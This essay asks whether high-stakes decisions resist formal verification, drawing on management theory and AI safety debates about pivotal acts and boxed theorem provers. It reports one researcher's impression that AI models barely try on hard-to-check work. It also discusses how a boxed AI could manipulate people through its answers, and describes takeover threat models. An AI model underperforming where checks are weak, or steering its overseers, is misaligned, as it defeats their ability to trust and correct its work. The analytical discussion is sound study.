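# Are the most consequential decisions the least formalizable?

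## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Formal verification is the practice of proving, in steps that a computer can check, that a program or design meets a precisely written requirement. It has long been a specialist field, though it has produced an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and cryptographic software. Some AI safety researchers now want to rely on it much more. They propose letting AI systems suggest code, designs or actions, and using only the suggestions that come with a proof of safety. Sceptics answer that strategy, persuasion, the design of institutions and the choice of what to research shape the future more than any program does, and that nobody can specify what makes decisions in these areas right in terms a machine could check.

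Anyone who is told that the factors of 91 are 7 and 13 can check the answer by multiplying, whoever supplied it. No computer program can check whether a laboratory has chosen the right research programme to fund. The laboratory can ask for reasons, look at track records, and wait ten years to see what the programme yields, but it will still not know what the programme it turned down would have found. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, puts steering a body of research among the tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement errs systematically.

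### Specifications, certificates and checkers

A *formal specification* is a statement of what is required, precise enough for a machine to decide whether something meets it. For the question about 91, the requirement is two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 91. A *certificate* is evidence supplied with an output that lets a simple program confirm the output meets its specification. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes a program that takes an input x and returns an output y with a witness w, which serves as the certificate. A separate checker accepts the triple (x, y, w) only if w proves that y is correct for x. For example, when x is 91 and y is "not a prime", w can be the pair (7, 13). The checker can then confirm y with one multiplication, so the user doesn't have to take it on trust.

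The program that does the multiplying is the *trusted checker*, which people rely on even when they do not trust the source of the answer. They can trust it because it is small and well understood, and because they can test it. Where a specification covers every possible input, as it usually does for software, the certificate is a proof, and the checker confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. The developers of Lean (2026), a widely used proof assistant, list a reference kernel (the core that checks proofs) and several independent ones. If two kernels give different results for the same proof, at least one of them has a bug. According to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019), a wrong answer gets through only if the main program produces it and the checker misses it.

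This matters for AI because it lets people use an output without trusting whatever produced it. The computer scientist Kleppmann remarked in *Prediction* (2025) that it does not matter if a language model hallucinates nonsense when writing a proof, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) bases a safety agenda on the same idea. It proposes combining an AI system with a safety specification, a mathematical model of the world the system acts on, and a verifier that produces an auditable proof. The resulting guarantee can hold even if nobody understands the AI's inner workings.

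Checkability also affects what AI learns to do well. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Consistent with this, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes models that seem barely to try on work that is very hard to check, especially conceptual work and writing. This is one researcher's impression, but it shows why the dispute matters in practice. If the sceptics are right about which decisions matter, people will find it hardest to check AI's work on the decisions where checking is most needed.

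### Four conditions for being formalizable

A task is *formalizable* if someone can write an adequate formal specification for it and check outputs against it. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six characteristics of a well-structured problem, including a definite criterion for testing solutions with a mechanizable way to apply it, an accurate representation of the laws that govern the outside world, and practicable amounts of computation. A further concern in work on software verification is that a definite criterion can still be the wrong one. Together, these give four conditions for a task to be formalizable: someone can state the requirement, the statement captures what people want, someone can model the relevant part of the world, and the check takes a practicable amount of computation.

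Any of these can fail while the others hold. Suppose a hospital wants software to sort its surgical waiting list so that the patients who would be harmed most by delay come first.

As stated, the hospital's wish is not a specification. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) offers a rough test for specifications, drawn from designing tasks for AI agents. Two experts each write a checking program from the same description, and anything that passes one program should also pass the other. Bercovich would reject "make this game more fun" because its grading is subjective. The hospital's wish also fails until its doctors agree on a numerical urgency score. After that, the requirement is easy to state. The output must list patients in descending order of score.

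The statement now exists, but it is wrong. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses a sorting program of this kind to show what a proof cannot catch. It also examines 182 altered versions of textbook programs in which the specification and the plain-English requirement disagree, and all 182 still passed verification. Other software can detect some of these mismatches, but it also raises false alarms. A language model that read both texts side by side wrongly disputed 20 percent of the faithful specifications for these programs and missed a quarter of the cases in which the researchers had altered the English. Amster and colleagues got better results by having one model translate the specification back into English without seeing the requirement, and a second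 model compare the two English texts. The average of the detection rates on faithful and faulty pairs rose from 84.0 to 93.1 percent, though about half of that gain came from telling the model judging the match which kinds of mismatch to look for.

The hospital can repair its specification by adding a clause that requires the output to contain exactly the patients in the input. Deciding whether the urgency score captures what people mean by harm is harder, because a surgeon, a patient in pain and a hospital manager may weigh pain, lost work and the risk of death differently.

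Even a score on which everyone agrees is a prediction about what will happen to people's bodies over months. A specification about the ordering of scores concerns only the program's inputs and outputs, but one about harm concerns outcomes, so the verifier also needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how actions affect the part of the world the guarantee is about. Simon gives the example of Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, which often leaked, though Wright almost certainly didn't design them to. Anyone can state the requirement that a roof not leak, which is what the client wants, and anyone can check it for free when it rains. But Wright lacked a model good enough to test it on the plans.

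Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how errors in a model weaken a safety guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proved safe over n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, that lower bound is about 90 percent after 100 steps and about 37 percent after 1,000. A modeller can recover some assurance by using a *sound over-approximation*, a model that includes everything that can happen and may also include things that can't. Such a model admits every way a patient might behave, rather than predicting what the patient will do, and the verifier has to prove the guarantee for each of them. The more behaviour the model admits, the less the verifier can prove.

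The remaining condition is that the check must not take too much time or work. A computer can confirm almost instantly that the scores descend and that no patient is missing. Confirming that the ordering spares people harm would take years of follow-up. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the similar example of learning whether a diet of bison and broccoli is good for the general population, which would also take years. A task can do well on every other condition and still fail this one. Simon observed that the best move in chess is well defined in principle, but programs could not compute it and had to maximise an approximate evaluation instead. Proofs have been laborious too. Kleppmann reports that seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009, and that proving them correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. He expects AI to make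 such work vastly cheaper, which would leave writing the right specification as the difficult part. AI progress therefore relaxes this condition more directly than the others.

The hospital ends up with a formalizable task (order these patients by score) inside one that is not (decide who should wait). Simon doubted, because of cases like this, that any real boundary divides well-structured problems from ill-structured ones. Formalizability is also a matter of degree, and the laboratory's funding question is near the least formalizable end. Two experts would write different checkers for it, and neither checker would capture everything the laboratory cares about. No model predicts discoveries that nobody has made, and the only sound test is to run the programmes and wait.

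### Stakes and leverage

"Important" needs to be defined as carefully as "formalizable". The *stakes* of a decision are how much better the outcome is if it is made well rather than badly. Its *leverage* is how much it changes later decisions and outcomes for a given effort.

Simon quotes an old account of how the British navy designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord and an assistant set out in general terms the speed, range, armour and offensive power they wanted. About fourteen departments then worked out the propellers, the ammunition stores, the wiring and the boats, and Simon was struck by how well structured each department's problem had become. The first choice had great leverage, because a few loosely worded preferences determined what everyone else would work on. The layout of the ammunition stores had little leverage but very high stakes, because a bad layout could sink the ship.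 A choice can also have high leverage and low stakes. An architect who starts with the facade will end up with a different house from one who starts with the floor plan, but the client might be equally happy with either.

People arguing over formal verification often conflate stakes with leverage. Its defenders like to cite flight controllers and cryptographic code, which have very high stakes but are weak evidence about leverage. Likewise, a sceptic who shows that the choices with the most leverage are vague has not shown that the choices with the highest stakes are vague.

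### Three readings of the claim

People who say that the most consequential decisions are the least formalizable may mean any of three things. Some mean it as a definition. An *unstructured decision* is one with no settled procedure for finding the problem, devising options or choosing among them, and parts of the management literature apply the term to important decisions almost by habit. If importance is part of the definition, the claim is true by definition and no case could count against it. This reading fails because the term can be workably defined without importance, as Simon showed. His definition uses six characteristics, none of which concerns what is at stake, and his examples of ill-structured problems include composing a fugue and playing a whole game of chess, where the stakes can be low.

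As a correlation, the claim is that more important decisions tend to be less formalizable. To refute it, someone would score a broad sample of decisions separately on importance and formalizability and find no negative association. Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, come close to such a test without intending one. They used language models to score 17,951 tasks from 894 US occupations on how feasible it is to train AI on them by reinforcement learning (learning from a reward signal), with ease of verification as one of eight criteria. The average score rises from 37.0 for entry-level workers to 42.9 in the middle of the hierarchy, then falls to its lowest point, 34.2, for executives. Scores follow a similar curve by pay, rising from 34.2 in the lowest-paid tenth of jobs to 42.7 in the eighth tenth and falling to 39.0 in the highest, although salary shows no clear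 association of its own once the researchers account for seniority. The drop among executives fits the claim, particularly if seniority tracks leverage. But rank and pay are crude measures of importance, and tasks that need a human body automatically score zero, which probably explains much of why scores are low at the bottom.

The most ambitious reading is causal, that whatever makes a decision important also makes it hard to specify. One possible mechanism is the number of people affected. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) argued that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity, so a policy that affects everyone has no agreed criterion of success. Some recent measurements offer some support for this mechanism. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues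 (2026) compared how well programs, written criteria and a model trained directly on the texts could predict 317 million real verdicts on texts, from merged code to accepted papers. The part of the verdicts that written criteria failed to capture was among the largest in peer review, and it tended to grow with the number of judges (a correlation of 0.46). However, the number of judges is not the same as importance, and Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have identified what the written criteria miss.

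Optimisation is another candidate. A measurable proxy for harm may track harm well in ordinary conditions but stop tracking it once a capable system targets the proxy, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to stay reliable under strong optimisation. If more important decisions attract stronger optimisation, they need better specifications than trivial ones do.

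To refute the causal reading, someone would have to make a task more important and find it no harder to specify. This is easy if importance means stakes, since a sorting algorithm has the same specification in a music player and in a hospital. Leverage is harder to test because high-leverage decisions are often new, and novelty alone might explain why nobody has specified them. If more important decisions were no harder to specify than equally familiar but less important ones, importance would not be the cause.

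The claim also comes in two strengths. The strong form says that nothing important is formalizable, so a single counterexample refutes it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers routinely write safety specifications for automated controllers, including some that fly aircraft, so the strong form is false wherever "important" means high stakes. The moderate form says that most leverage lies in decisions that can't be formalized. Because this is a claim about shares, examples of verified kernels and controllers don't refute it, however many there are. Refuting it would require showing that formalizable decisions carry the larger part of the leverage. A defender of formal verification could grant the moderate form and still reply that a catastrophe, whatever decision set it off, has to pass through some physical or digital chokepoint where a precise rule could stop it.

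## The case from management and the professions

Decades before anyone proposed checking an AI's work with proofs, writers on management and the professions argued that formal procedures could not capture important decisions. They were thinking of office computers. Between 1955 and 1970, companies used computers for payrolls, orders and stock records, while senior managers made decisions much as before. In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, Gorry and Scott Morton (1971) complained that very few of the new systems had significantly affected management. To explain why, they used a distinction drawn in 1960 by Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research.

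### Decisions without a procedure

Simon called a decision *programmed* if it is so repetitive and routine that the organisation has a definite procedure for it. *Nonprogrammed* decisions are "novel, unstructured and consequential". An organisation might have no ready-made method for a decision because it is new, because it is elusive or complex, or because it is important enough to deserve individual treatment. Simon regarded the two kinds as ends of a continuum.

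The sceptics' claim is partly circular because the last of these reasons makes importance part of the definition. The other two reasons don't depend on importance, since a trivial decision can also be novel or elusive.

Simon wrote that when no procedure exists, the organisation has to fall back on its general capacity for intelligent, adaptive problem solving. In another 1960 essay, discussed in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002), he put flexible, general-purpose problem solving first among the areas where people kept their greatest advantage over machines. He was describing the division of labour he expected, and he was otherwise known for bold predictions about AI. His definition of nonprogrammed decisions does not rule out a machine making them.

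A decision that Simon would call nonprogrammed may still be checkable. The term means that no procedure exists for making the decision, whereas a certificate is a means of checking it. Mathematicians have no routine for finding the proof of a hard theorem, so the search counts as nonprogrammed, yet a small program can check the proof. Simon noted in 1973 that a mechanical proof checker gives theorem proving the definite test that a well-structured problem requires, even though finding the proof may take an analogy or a new representation that nobody listed in advance. A sceptic about verification therefore has to show that important decisions lack a test, which is a stronger claim than that no procedure exists for making them.

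Simon also divided decision making into phases, which are more useful for locating the difficulty. *Intelligence*, in the military sense, is searching the environment for conditions that call for a decision, *design* is inventing and developing possible courses of action, and *choice* is selecting one. The phases follow three questions from the philosopher John Dewey: what is the problem, what are the alternatives, and which is best? In practice the phases nest, since designing an option may raise a new problem with its own three phases.

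Gorry and Scott Morton call a problem fully structured when someone can write rules for all three phases. Their example is restocking a warehouse when demand, delivery times and costs are known. Suppose the warehouse uses 1,200 of a part each year (D), placing an order costs $50 whatever its size (K), and keeping one part in stock for a year costs $3 (h). The order size that minimises the yearly cost is √(2DK/h), or 200 parts. If delivery takes two weeks, the warehouse will use about 46 parts while it waits, so it should reorder when the stock falls to 46. That threshold handles the intelligence phase, the formula handles design, and choice is automatic because the formula gives only one answer.

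People normally write a formal specification after the first round of intelligence, so it can help with design and choice but not with finding the problem. For example, a checker for order quantities can't establish that the company should have been working on stock levels.

### Where managers' important decisions fall

Gorry and Scott Morton combined Simon's distinction with a classification by Robert Anthony, a management scholar at Harvard, who had sorted managers' activities by purpose. In *strategic planning*, managers settle the organisation's objectives and the resources and policies for pursuing them. In *management control*, they see that people use those resources effectively and efficiently. *Operational control* is the business of getting specific tasks done. The resulting grid has structured decisions at the top and unstructured ones at the bottom, with a band of semi-structured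 decisions between them in which one or two of Simon's phases lack rules. These are some of the examples:

| | Operational control | Management control | Strategic planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Largely structured** | Handling customers' orders; reordering high-volume parts | Analysing variances in engineered costs; short-term forecasting | Choosing an oil company's mix of tankers; locating a factory |
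| **Largely unstructured** | Managing a project under way; scheduling jobs on machines | Preparing a budget; planning sales and production | Mergers and acquisitions; planning new products |

Strategic planning seems hard to verify formally. A few senior people do it, and their work is nonroutine and often creative. They use broad information that comes largely from outside the organisation, and they have to predict how the organisation and its surroundings will change. Gorry and Scott Morton add that the complexity of the problems makes it hard to appraise the quality of the planning. Planners lack the reliable world model and practicable check that formal verification needs.

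Gorry and Scott Morton used their grid to make a claim that sceptics of formalization still make. They wrote that most of the decisions that significantly affect a company are unstructured, and that "managers of stature" make most of their significant decisions in that half of the grid. They gave no count of decisions and no survey of managers, and they described their examples as illustrative only. They did point to the small effect that fifteen years of computing had had on senior management. They attributed this to a shortage of people who could draw out a manager's picture of the business and turn it into a model, not to a lack of technology or any limit to what can be formalized. They wanted more modelling of unstructured decisions, and they expected the line between structured and unstructured to keep moving.

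*An experimental validation of the Gorry and Scott Morton framework* (1989) reports a laboratory study with MBA students that found firm support for the framework's assumption that the information a system needs varies with the type of system in the direction it predicts. This finding leaves open whether the most consequential decisions are the unstructured ones.

Two of the strategic examples in the table count against the claim. When an oil company chooses between large tankers, small tankers and pipelines, economics largely settles the trade-offs, and Gorry and Scott Morton expected simulation models to determine the answer. They said much the same about locating factories and warehouses, and about the whole structure of a distribution system. Elsewhere in the paper they estimated that changing a distribution system might cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so by their account a model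 could largely determine one of a company's most expensive decisions.

Some everyday operational decisions are also unstructured. Deciding which job to run on which machine was one of them in 1971, because no good model existed. Each such decision has little effect, though Gorry and Scott Morton point out that together they involve large sums over a year. Because the grid includes both structured strategic decisions and unstructured operational ones, it supports at most a tendency for more consequential decisions to be less formalizable. In the tanker fleet and factory decisions, unlike the merger, everyone involved has more or less accepted an objective before the modelling starts.

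### Choosing which problem to solve

In *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action*, Donald Schön (1983), who studied how professionals think, opposed the doctrine that professional work consists in solving problems by applying science. Applied science identifies the best means to an end, so it needs an agreed end first. Schön took this point from the sociologist Nathan Glazer, who used it to rank the professions. Glazer argued that medicine, law and business could build up systematic knowledge because their ends were unambiguous (health, success in litigation, profit), while social work, education and town planning could not because their ends shifted.

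Schön then argued that even engineers and doctors do not receive their problems ready-made. Professionals deciding what road to build face a confusing mix of geographical, financial and political issues. Once they have chosen a road, they can use established techniques to work out how best to build it. If the road then unexpectedly destroys a neighbourhood, they again face a confusing situation. Schön called deciding what to attend to, and what counts as wrong with the situation, *problem setting*. Technical work depends on problem setting, which is not itself technical. When people's ends conflict, there is as yet no problem for a technique to solve, and applied research cannot resolve the conflict.

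Technique can fail even after someone has defined the problem. A doctor who recognises measles can use a standard treatment, but a case that is not in the books has none. A nutritionist may plan a programme for a Central American village and find that the situation is no longer the one the plan was made for. The doctor with the unfamiliar case and the nutritionist both know what outcome to aim for, but neither has a model that fits the situation.

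In his best-known image, Schön described professional practice as a landscape with high, hard ground, where practitioners can use research-based technique, and a swampy lowland of confusing messes that no technique can solve. He argued that the problems on the high ground, however interesting technically, are often relatively unimportant to clients or society, while those of greatest human concern are in the swamp, so professionals have to choose between rigour and relevance.

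The steps about ends and problem setting are persuasive, and they bear on leverage, because whoever decides which road to build determines what every engineer on the project does next. But they do not show that the swamp holds the more important problems, and some of Schön's own examples count against that claim. Kidney dialysis keeps people alive through the most rigorous kind of technique. Schön mentions it because demand exceeded what the country was willing to pay for, which is a swamp problem, but that problem arose only because the technical one had mattered so much. He also recounts how British and American scientists used applied mathematics in the Second World War to hunt submarines and track bombs. Few problems were of greater human concern at the time, and the scientists could be rigorous about them because the war had settled what everyone wanted.

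The nearest thing Schön has to evidence is what happened to that mathematics after the war. Once digital computers arrived, systems analysts and management scientists built formal models of inventory control, transport, land use, medical care, criminal justice and the economy. By the late 1960s, he writes, almost every problem that had been described had a model. By the early 1980s, even modellers increasingly agreed that the early hopes had been greatly inflated. The models had proved useful in inventory control and logistics but had generally failed in business management, housing policy and criminal justice.

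Schön also describes how the failures could go unnoticed. Some analysts blamed "personality" or "politics" when their advice was rejected. An industrial engineer might simplify a factory's actual layout to make it easier to analyse. Designers of management information systems could overlook the games of control and evasion that their systems set off among staff. Each of these analysts could have produced a result that was correct for the model but wrong for the organisation, a danger with any proof that rests on a poor world model.

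This history fits the sceptics' case, but it is a participant's summary. Schön doesn't name the models, count the successes and failures, or say what would have counted as success. Housing policy differs from inventory control in importance, but also in its data, in how far people agree about its aims, and in how people respond to being managed. His account can't show which of these differences explains the results.

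Simon, one of the thinkers Schön criticised, had proposed a science of design based on optimisation. In an example Schön quotes from him, the task is to find the cheapest diet that supplies enough vitamins and minerals, stays within 2,000 calories a day and includes rutabaga no more than once a week, given the price and nutritional content of each food. A program can easily check whether a proposed diet meets these limits. If the costs and limits are linear, a solver can also supply numbers that prove no cheaper diet exists. Schön objected that such a science applies only after someone has extracted a well-formed problem from a messy situation.

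Simon had already conceded much of this ten years earlier, when he wrote that it was hardly an exaggeration to say there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalized for a problem solver. He agreed too that much of the effort goes into giving problems their structure, but he denied that this needs some unknown kind of thinking that a machine could not have. He also denied that structuring is the only real work, because then a person given several tasks from the same environment would find only the first one difficult. The two men agreed that problems need setting before anyone can optimise, but disagreed about whether setting them is a further problem of the same kind. Even if Simon was right, his view supports automation more than verification, because a machine that can frame a problem as well as a person can still doesn't provide a test of whether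 the frame is a good one.

### Problems without a final test

Rittel and Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, gave reasons why such a test might not exist. In their 1973 paper, where they also denied that there is an undisputed public good, they contrasted *tame* problems, such as solving an equation or forcing checkmate in five moves, with the *wicked* problems of public policy. They listed ten properties of wicked problems, several of which would make it impossible to write a specification.

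A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because how people describe it depends on how they propose to solve it. Someone who traces poverty to a weak regional economy has a different problem from someone who traces it to a lack of skills. Nobody can list all the possible solutions, so nobody can show that one is the best. There is also no rule for when to stop, so planners stop when they run out of money, time or patience. Solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and people with different interests will judge them differently. No test of a solution is final, because a policy's consequences spread for years and may eventually outweigh its intended benefits.

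Every attempt at a wicked problem is also a one-shot operation that leaves traces nobody can undo. A city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then easily remove it. When a decision is small and reversible, people can make up for a vague specification by trying something and looking at the result. They can do less of this as the consequences become larger and more permanent. Importance therefore makes a decision harder to check, and this doesn't depend on how anyone defines "important". People can still check a decision by proof instead of experiment if they can state the requirement and have an adequate model. Engineers have both for a motorway bridge, but not for the motorway's effect on a city.

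Rittel and Webber, like Schön, argued from examples and did not estimate how many public problems have these properties. Not every important one does. The smallpox campaign involved many messy decisions about people and money, but its goal could be tested. The World Health Organization could declare smallpox eradicated in 1980 because eradication had an agreed meaning and nobody had found a naturally occurring case since 1977.

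### Where small changes do the most

None of these authors measured leverage. Donella Meadows (1999), in *Leverage Points*, at least tried to rank it. She was a systems analyst who had trained under Jay Forrester at MIT, where researchers built computer models of companies, cities and the world economy, and she defined a leverage point as a place where a small shift can produce big changes throughout a system. Her final list has twelve, from the weakest to the strongest:

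1. Constants and parameters, such as taxes, subsidies and standards.
2. The size of buffers, such as the stock a shop keeps.
3. The physical structure of stocks and flows, such as a road network.
4. The length of delays.
5. The strength of negative feedback loops, which correct deviations.
6. The gain of positive feedback loops, which drive growth or collapse.
7. Who does and does not have access to information.
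8. The rules, including incentives, punishments and constraints.
9. The power to change the system's own structure.
10. The goals of the system.
11. The mindset, or paradigm, from which the goals and rules arise.
12. The power to transcend paradigms.

Meadows's order seems to run from the measurable, such as a tax rate, to the vague, such as a paradigm, which is hardly even a statement. Meadows guessed that 99 percent of people's attention goes to parameters, although changing them rarely changes how a system behaves. For example, decades of the strictest air pollution standards in the world had left the air in Los Angeles less dirty but not clean. Changing a goal has more effect, because everything lower in the order is adjusted to serve it. On this view, a verifier who proves that a controller keeps some quantity within its limits is working where changes have little effect.

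Meadows made an important exception for parameters that move into a range where they set off something stronger. An interest rate or a birth rate can do this because it controls the gain of a positive feedback loop. She thought such critical numbers were much rarer than people suppose. She wrote the first version of her list, with nine entries, on a flip chart during a meeting about world trade that had exasperated her, and she later described it as "not exactly tightly reasoned". The revised list draws on decades of modelling by many analysts, but Meadows called it a work in progress and warned that it is dangerous to generalise about complex systems. She did not rank the entries by a common measure of effect per unit of effort.

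Her account of the middle entries undermines the ladder. In 1986 the US government began requiring factories to report their hazardous air emissions publicly each year. The requirement did not limit the emissions or fine factories for them, but she says they had fallen 40 percent by 1990. She credits corporate shame, but does not compare these factories with any that did not have to report. If she is right, a requirement so precise that a computer could check much of the compliance did more than many adjustments to a standard. She ranks rules higher still, and one of her examples is the limit of two four-year terms for a US president. A clerk can check whether a candidate has already served twice, but not whether two terms are better than one or three.

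## The case from machines that only prove theorems

AI safety researchers have a sharper version of the management writers' argument from what office computers had failed to do. It starts from a machine that can prove nearly any theorem people give it. If the most consequential decisions were formalizable, the owner of such a machine ought to be able to change the course of events with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and expects advanced AI to kill everyone, said in 2021 that he would switch to building one if he could see how to save the world with it, but he couldn't see how.

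### The exchange of September 2021

Yudkowsky had the conversation with Richard Ngo, a fellow AI safety researcher who was more hopeful than he was, on 5 September 2021 in a chat channel that MIRI had set up. Yudkowsky argued that once somebody can build an AI able to destroy the world, too many others will be able to do so within three months to two years. He argued that humanity survives only if one of the first builders uses its AI for a *pivotal act*, one powerful enough to stop the rest. His stock example is self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the kind of chip that AI runs on. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to show how powerful the act would have to be.

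Ngo asked whether this view ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that if an AI could perform a pivotal act just by proving theorems, "it would immediately trump everything else as the obvious line of research to pursue". He gave the example of aliens who promise a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement about whole numbers whose claimed proof many mathematicians reject. In that case, he thought, a plausible way to survive would be to build a "shallow mind" that memorised a vast number of proof patterns and searched very widely, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do.

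The aliens are in the story because Yudkowsky knew of no theorem that would save the world by itself. Every world-saving task he could think of seemed much more dangerous than proving theorems. He said later that day that he could build "a very safe rock" if a rock could save the world.

### Why a prover looked safer

Ngo asked why solving scientific problems should be so much more dangerous than proving theorems. One difference is that a program can check a proof, whereas people have to read and judge a scientific result. Yudkowsky added that a scientist forms hypotheses about the real world, so an AI doing science has to model that world. It may also have to design experiments, which means planning actions for their consequences. He thought an AI with these abilities would be very close to having the ones needed to take over the world, much as a system that has learned to drive red cars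 can very nearly drive blue ones.

He didn't think a theorem prover would be safe by default. Human mathematicians pursue goals too, since they prove smaller results on the way to larger ones. He said he wouldn't know how to build even a pure theorem prover without killing everybody, though that task looked a lot easier to him.

Yudkowsky's unfinished dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* explores an extreme form of this restriction. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways for an untrustworthy one to do harm through its answers. Even telling people which of two policies is better would let it steer them. Alice eventually settles on a sealed machine that tries to prove a theorem chosen in advance, using the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, the standard foundation of mathematics. A verifier checks the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 otherwise.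 Thermite then destroys the proof, so no human ever sees it and nothing hidden in it can influence anyone.

If the verifier has no bugs, the AI can't make a false theorem look true. It can still withhold a proof it has found, so people can conclude very little from an output of 0.

Engineers can also get a complete circuit from an AI that gives them only one bit at a time, but only if they have a formal specification for it. Suppose some circuit that they can describe in 1,000 bits meets the specification. They ask whether any such description begins with 0 and require a proof either way. Once the first bit is settled, they ask the same question about the second. After 1,000 answers they have the whole circuit. The AI can't influence which circuit they get, because the questions pick out the first one in dictionary order.

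Bob agrees that Alice's final design might work, "but unfortunately it's now useless". Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. He says the box would put certain fields of mathematics decades ahead, but MIRI's own field only a week or a month ahead, because "most of our work is in thinking up the theorems, not proving them". Alice then asks for a machine that also suggests theorems, but that would again give the AI a rich channel to the outside, through which it could influence how people build later AIs.

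An obvious candidate for a world-saving theorem is that a particular AI design is safe. For example, the theorem might be that a program will choose a good action whenever it is given a true description of what each action leads to and how good each outcome is. A prover might well find such a program. But the description consists of a world model and a complete statement of what people want, which were also the hard parts of the hospital's waiting list. Anyone who could write them down would have done most of the work before using the prover.

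### Money, codes and an international body

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, an essay written in reply to the debate, nevertheless proposes a way to use a theorem prover to stop dangerous AI research. It assumes that the prover is strong in computer science as well as mathematics, and that its owners can read its proofs. They would first use it to make a fortune, perhaps in finance, materials science or nuclear energy. An earlier version of the plan, built around a question-answering AI, put the sum at $100 billion or more. The money would pay for an intelligence organisation devoted to finding dangerous AI research. The essay puts the annual budgets of the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA at $10 billion and $15 billion, so one very rich person could fund something similar for years. The prover would help the organisation by attacking widely used encryption and finding unknown flaws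 in software. The organisation would then win recognition as the international body responsible for the problem, and get dangerous research stopped.

Earning the money soon depends on things that can't be proved. A proof can establish that a trading rule makes a profit in a model of the market, but not that the market will keep resembling the model once other traders react. Nor can a proof establish that a new material will find buyers. One commenter on the essay also pointed out that many clever people are already trying to get rich with AI, and that a plan for making money is separate from a plan for saving the world with it.

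More of the work in codebreaking can be checked formally. A program can check whether a decryption key works or whether an input makes other software misbehave, but it can't check whose messages the organisation ought to read or whether a research project described in them is dangerous.

The prover has no role in the last step, on which the author admits to having spent much less time. This step depends on moral authority, persuading a small number of governments to give up their projects, and an agreement to keep computing power at its existing level. No proof can make a government consent. The earlier steps might even make consent harder to get, because the world would have little reason to trust an organisation that had grown powerful by reading other people's messages.

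The plan does show that a prover could supply resources, which can be used to gain influence. But whether dangerous research actually stops depends on the step that involves no theorem, which is what we would expect if the moderate form of the sceptics' claim is right.

### What the proofs of 2026 changed

Machines can now prove theorems that people could not, so there is some evidence about what follows. The closest match to the dialogue is Alice's own example, the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved it (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and it limits how far the number of primes can stray from the usual estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and independent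 mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers.

Alpöge also tried to produce a human-readable version. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), it ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians hope to extract new ideas from the code. Until they do, they have little more than Alice's box would have given them, namely the knowledge that the theorem is provable, which most of them had believed for decades.

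Many people asked what the proof meant for encryption, since encryption uses large primes. The answer in Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) is "nothing at all". Software that makes encryption keys picks random numbers and tests them until it finds a prime, so its designers need to know how many tries to expect. They can estimate this from the prime number theorem, proved in 1896, which shows that about one number in ln x is prime near a large number x, or about one in 710 for 1,024-bit numbers. The Riemann hypothesis narrows the margin of error on such counts but doesn't change the estimate.

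The proof did change what people think of AI. Yudkowsky, whose reaction Williams quotes, called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of enriched uranium. Williams concedes that he may be wrong, and that the ability to prove such things may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. On either view, the machine that found the proof is what matters outside mathematics. That machine, Claude, is a general-purpose model that also writes software and discusses people's plans with them, not the shallow specialist that Yudkowsky had thought might be safe.

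On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by its AI, along with a version for Lean. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, the result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, and so out of reach of any fast algorithm unless P equals NP. One such problem is splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. An algorithm from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8 percent of the maximum, and researchers now know they should stop looking for a fast one with a better guarantee. People outside the field who solve such problems for a living have the same algorithms they had in September, and a limit on worst cases doesn't stop them from doing better on the cases they meet.

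On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. The new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Lance Fortnow (2026) describes a machine-checked proof and the simpler proofs that other researchers produced within days.

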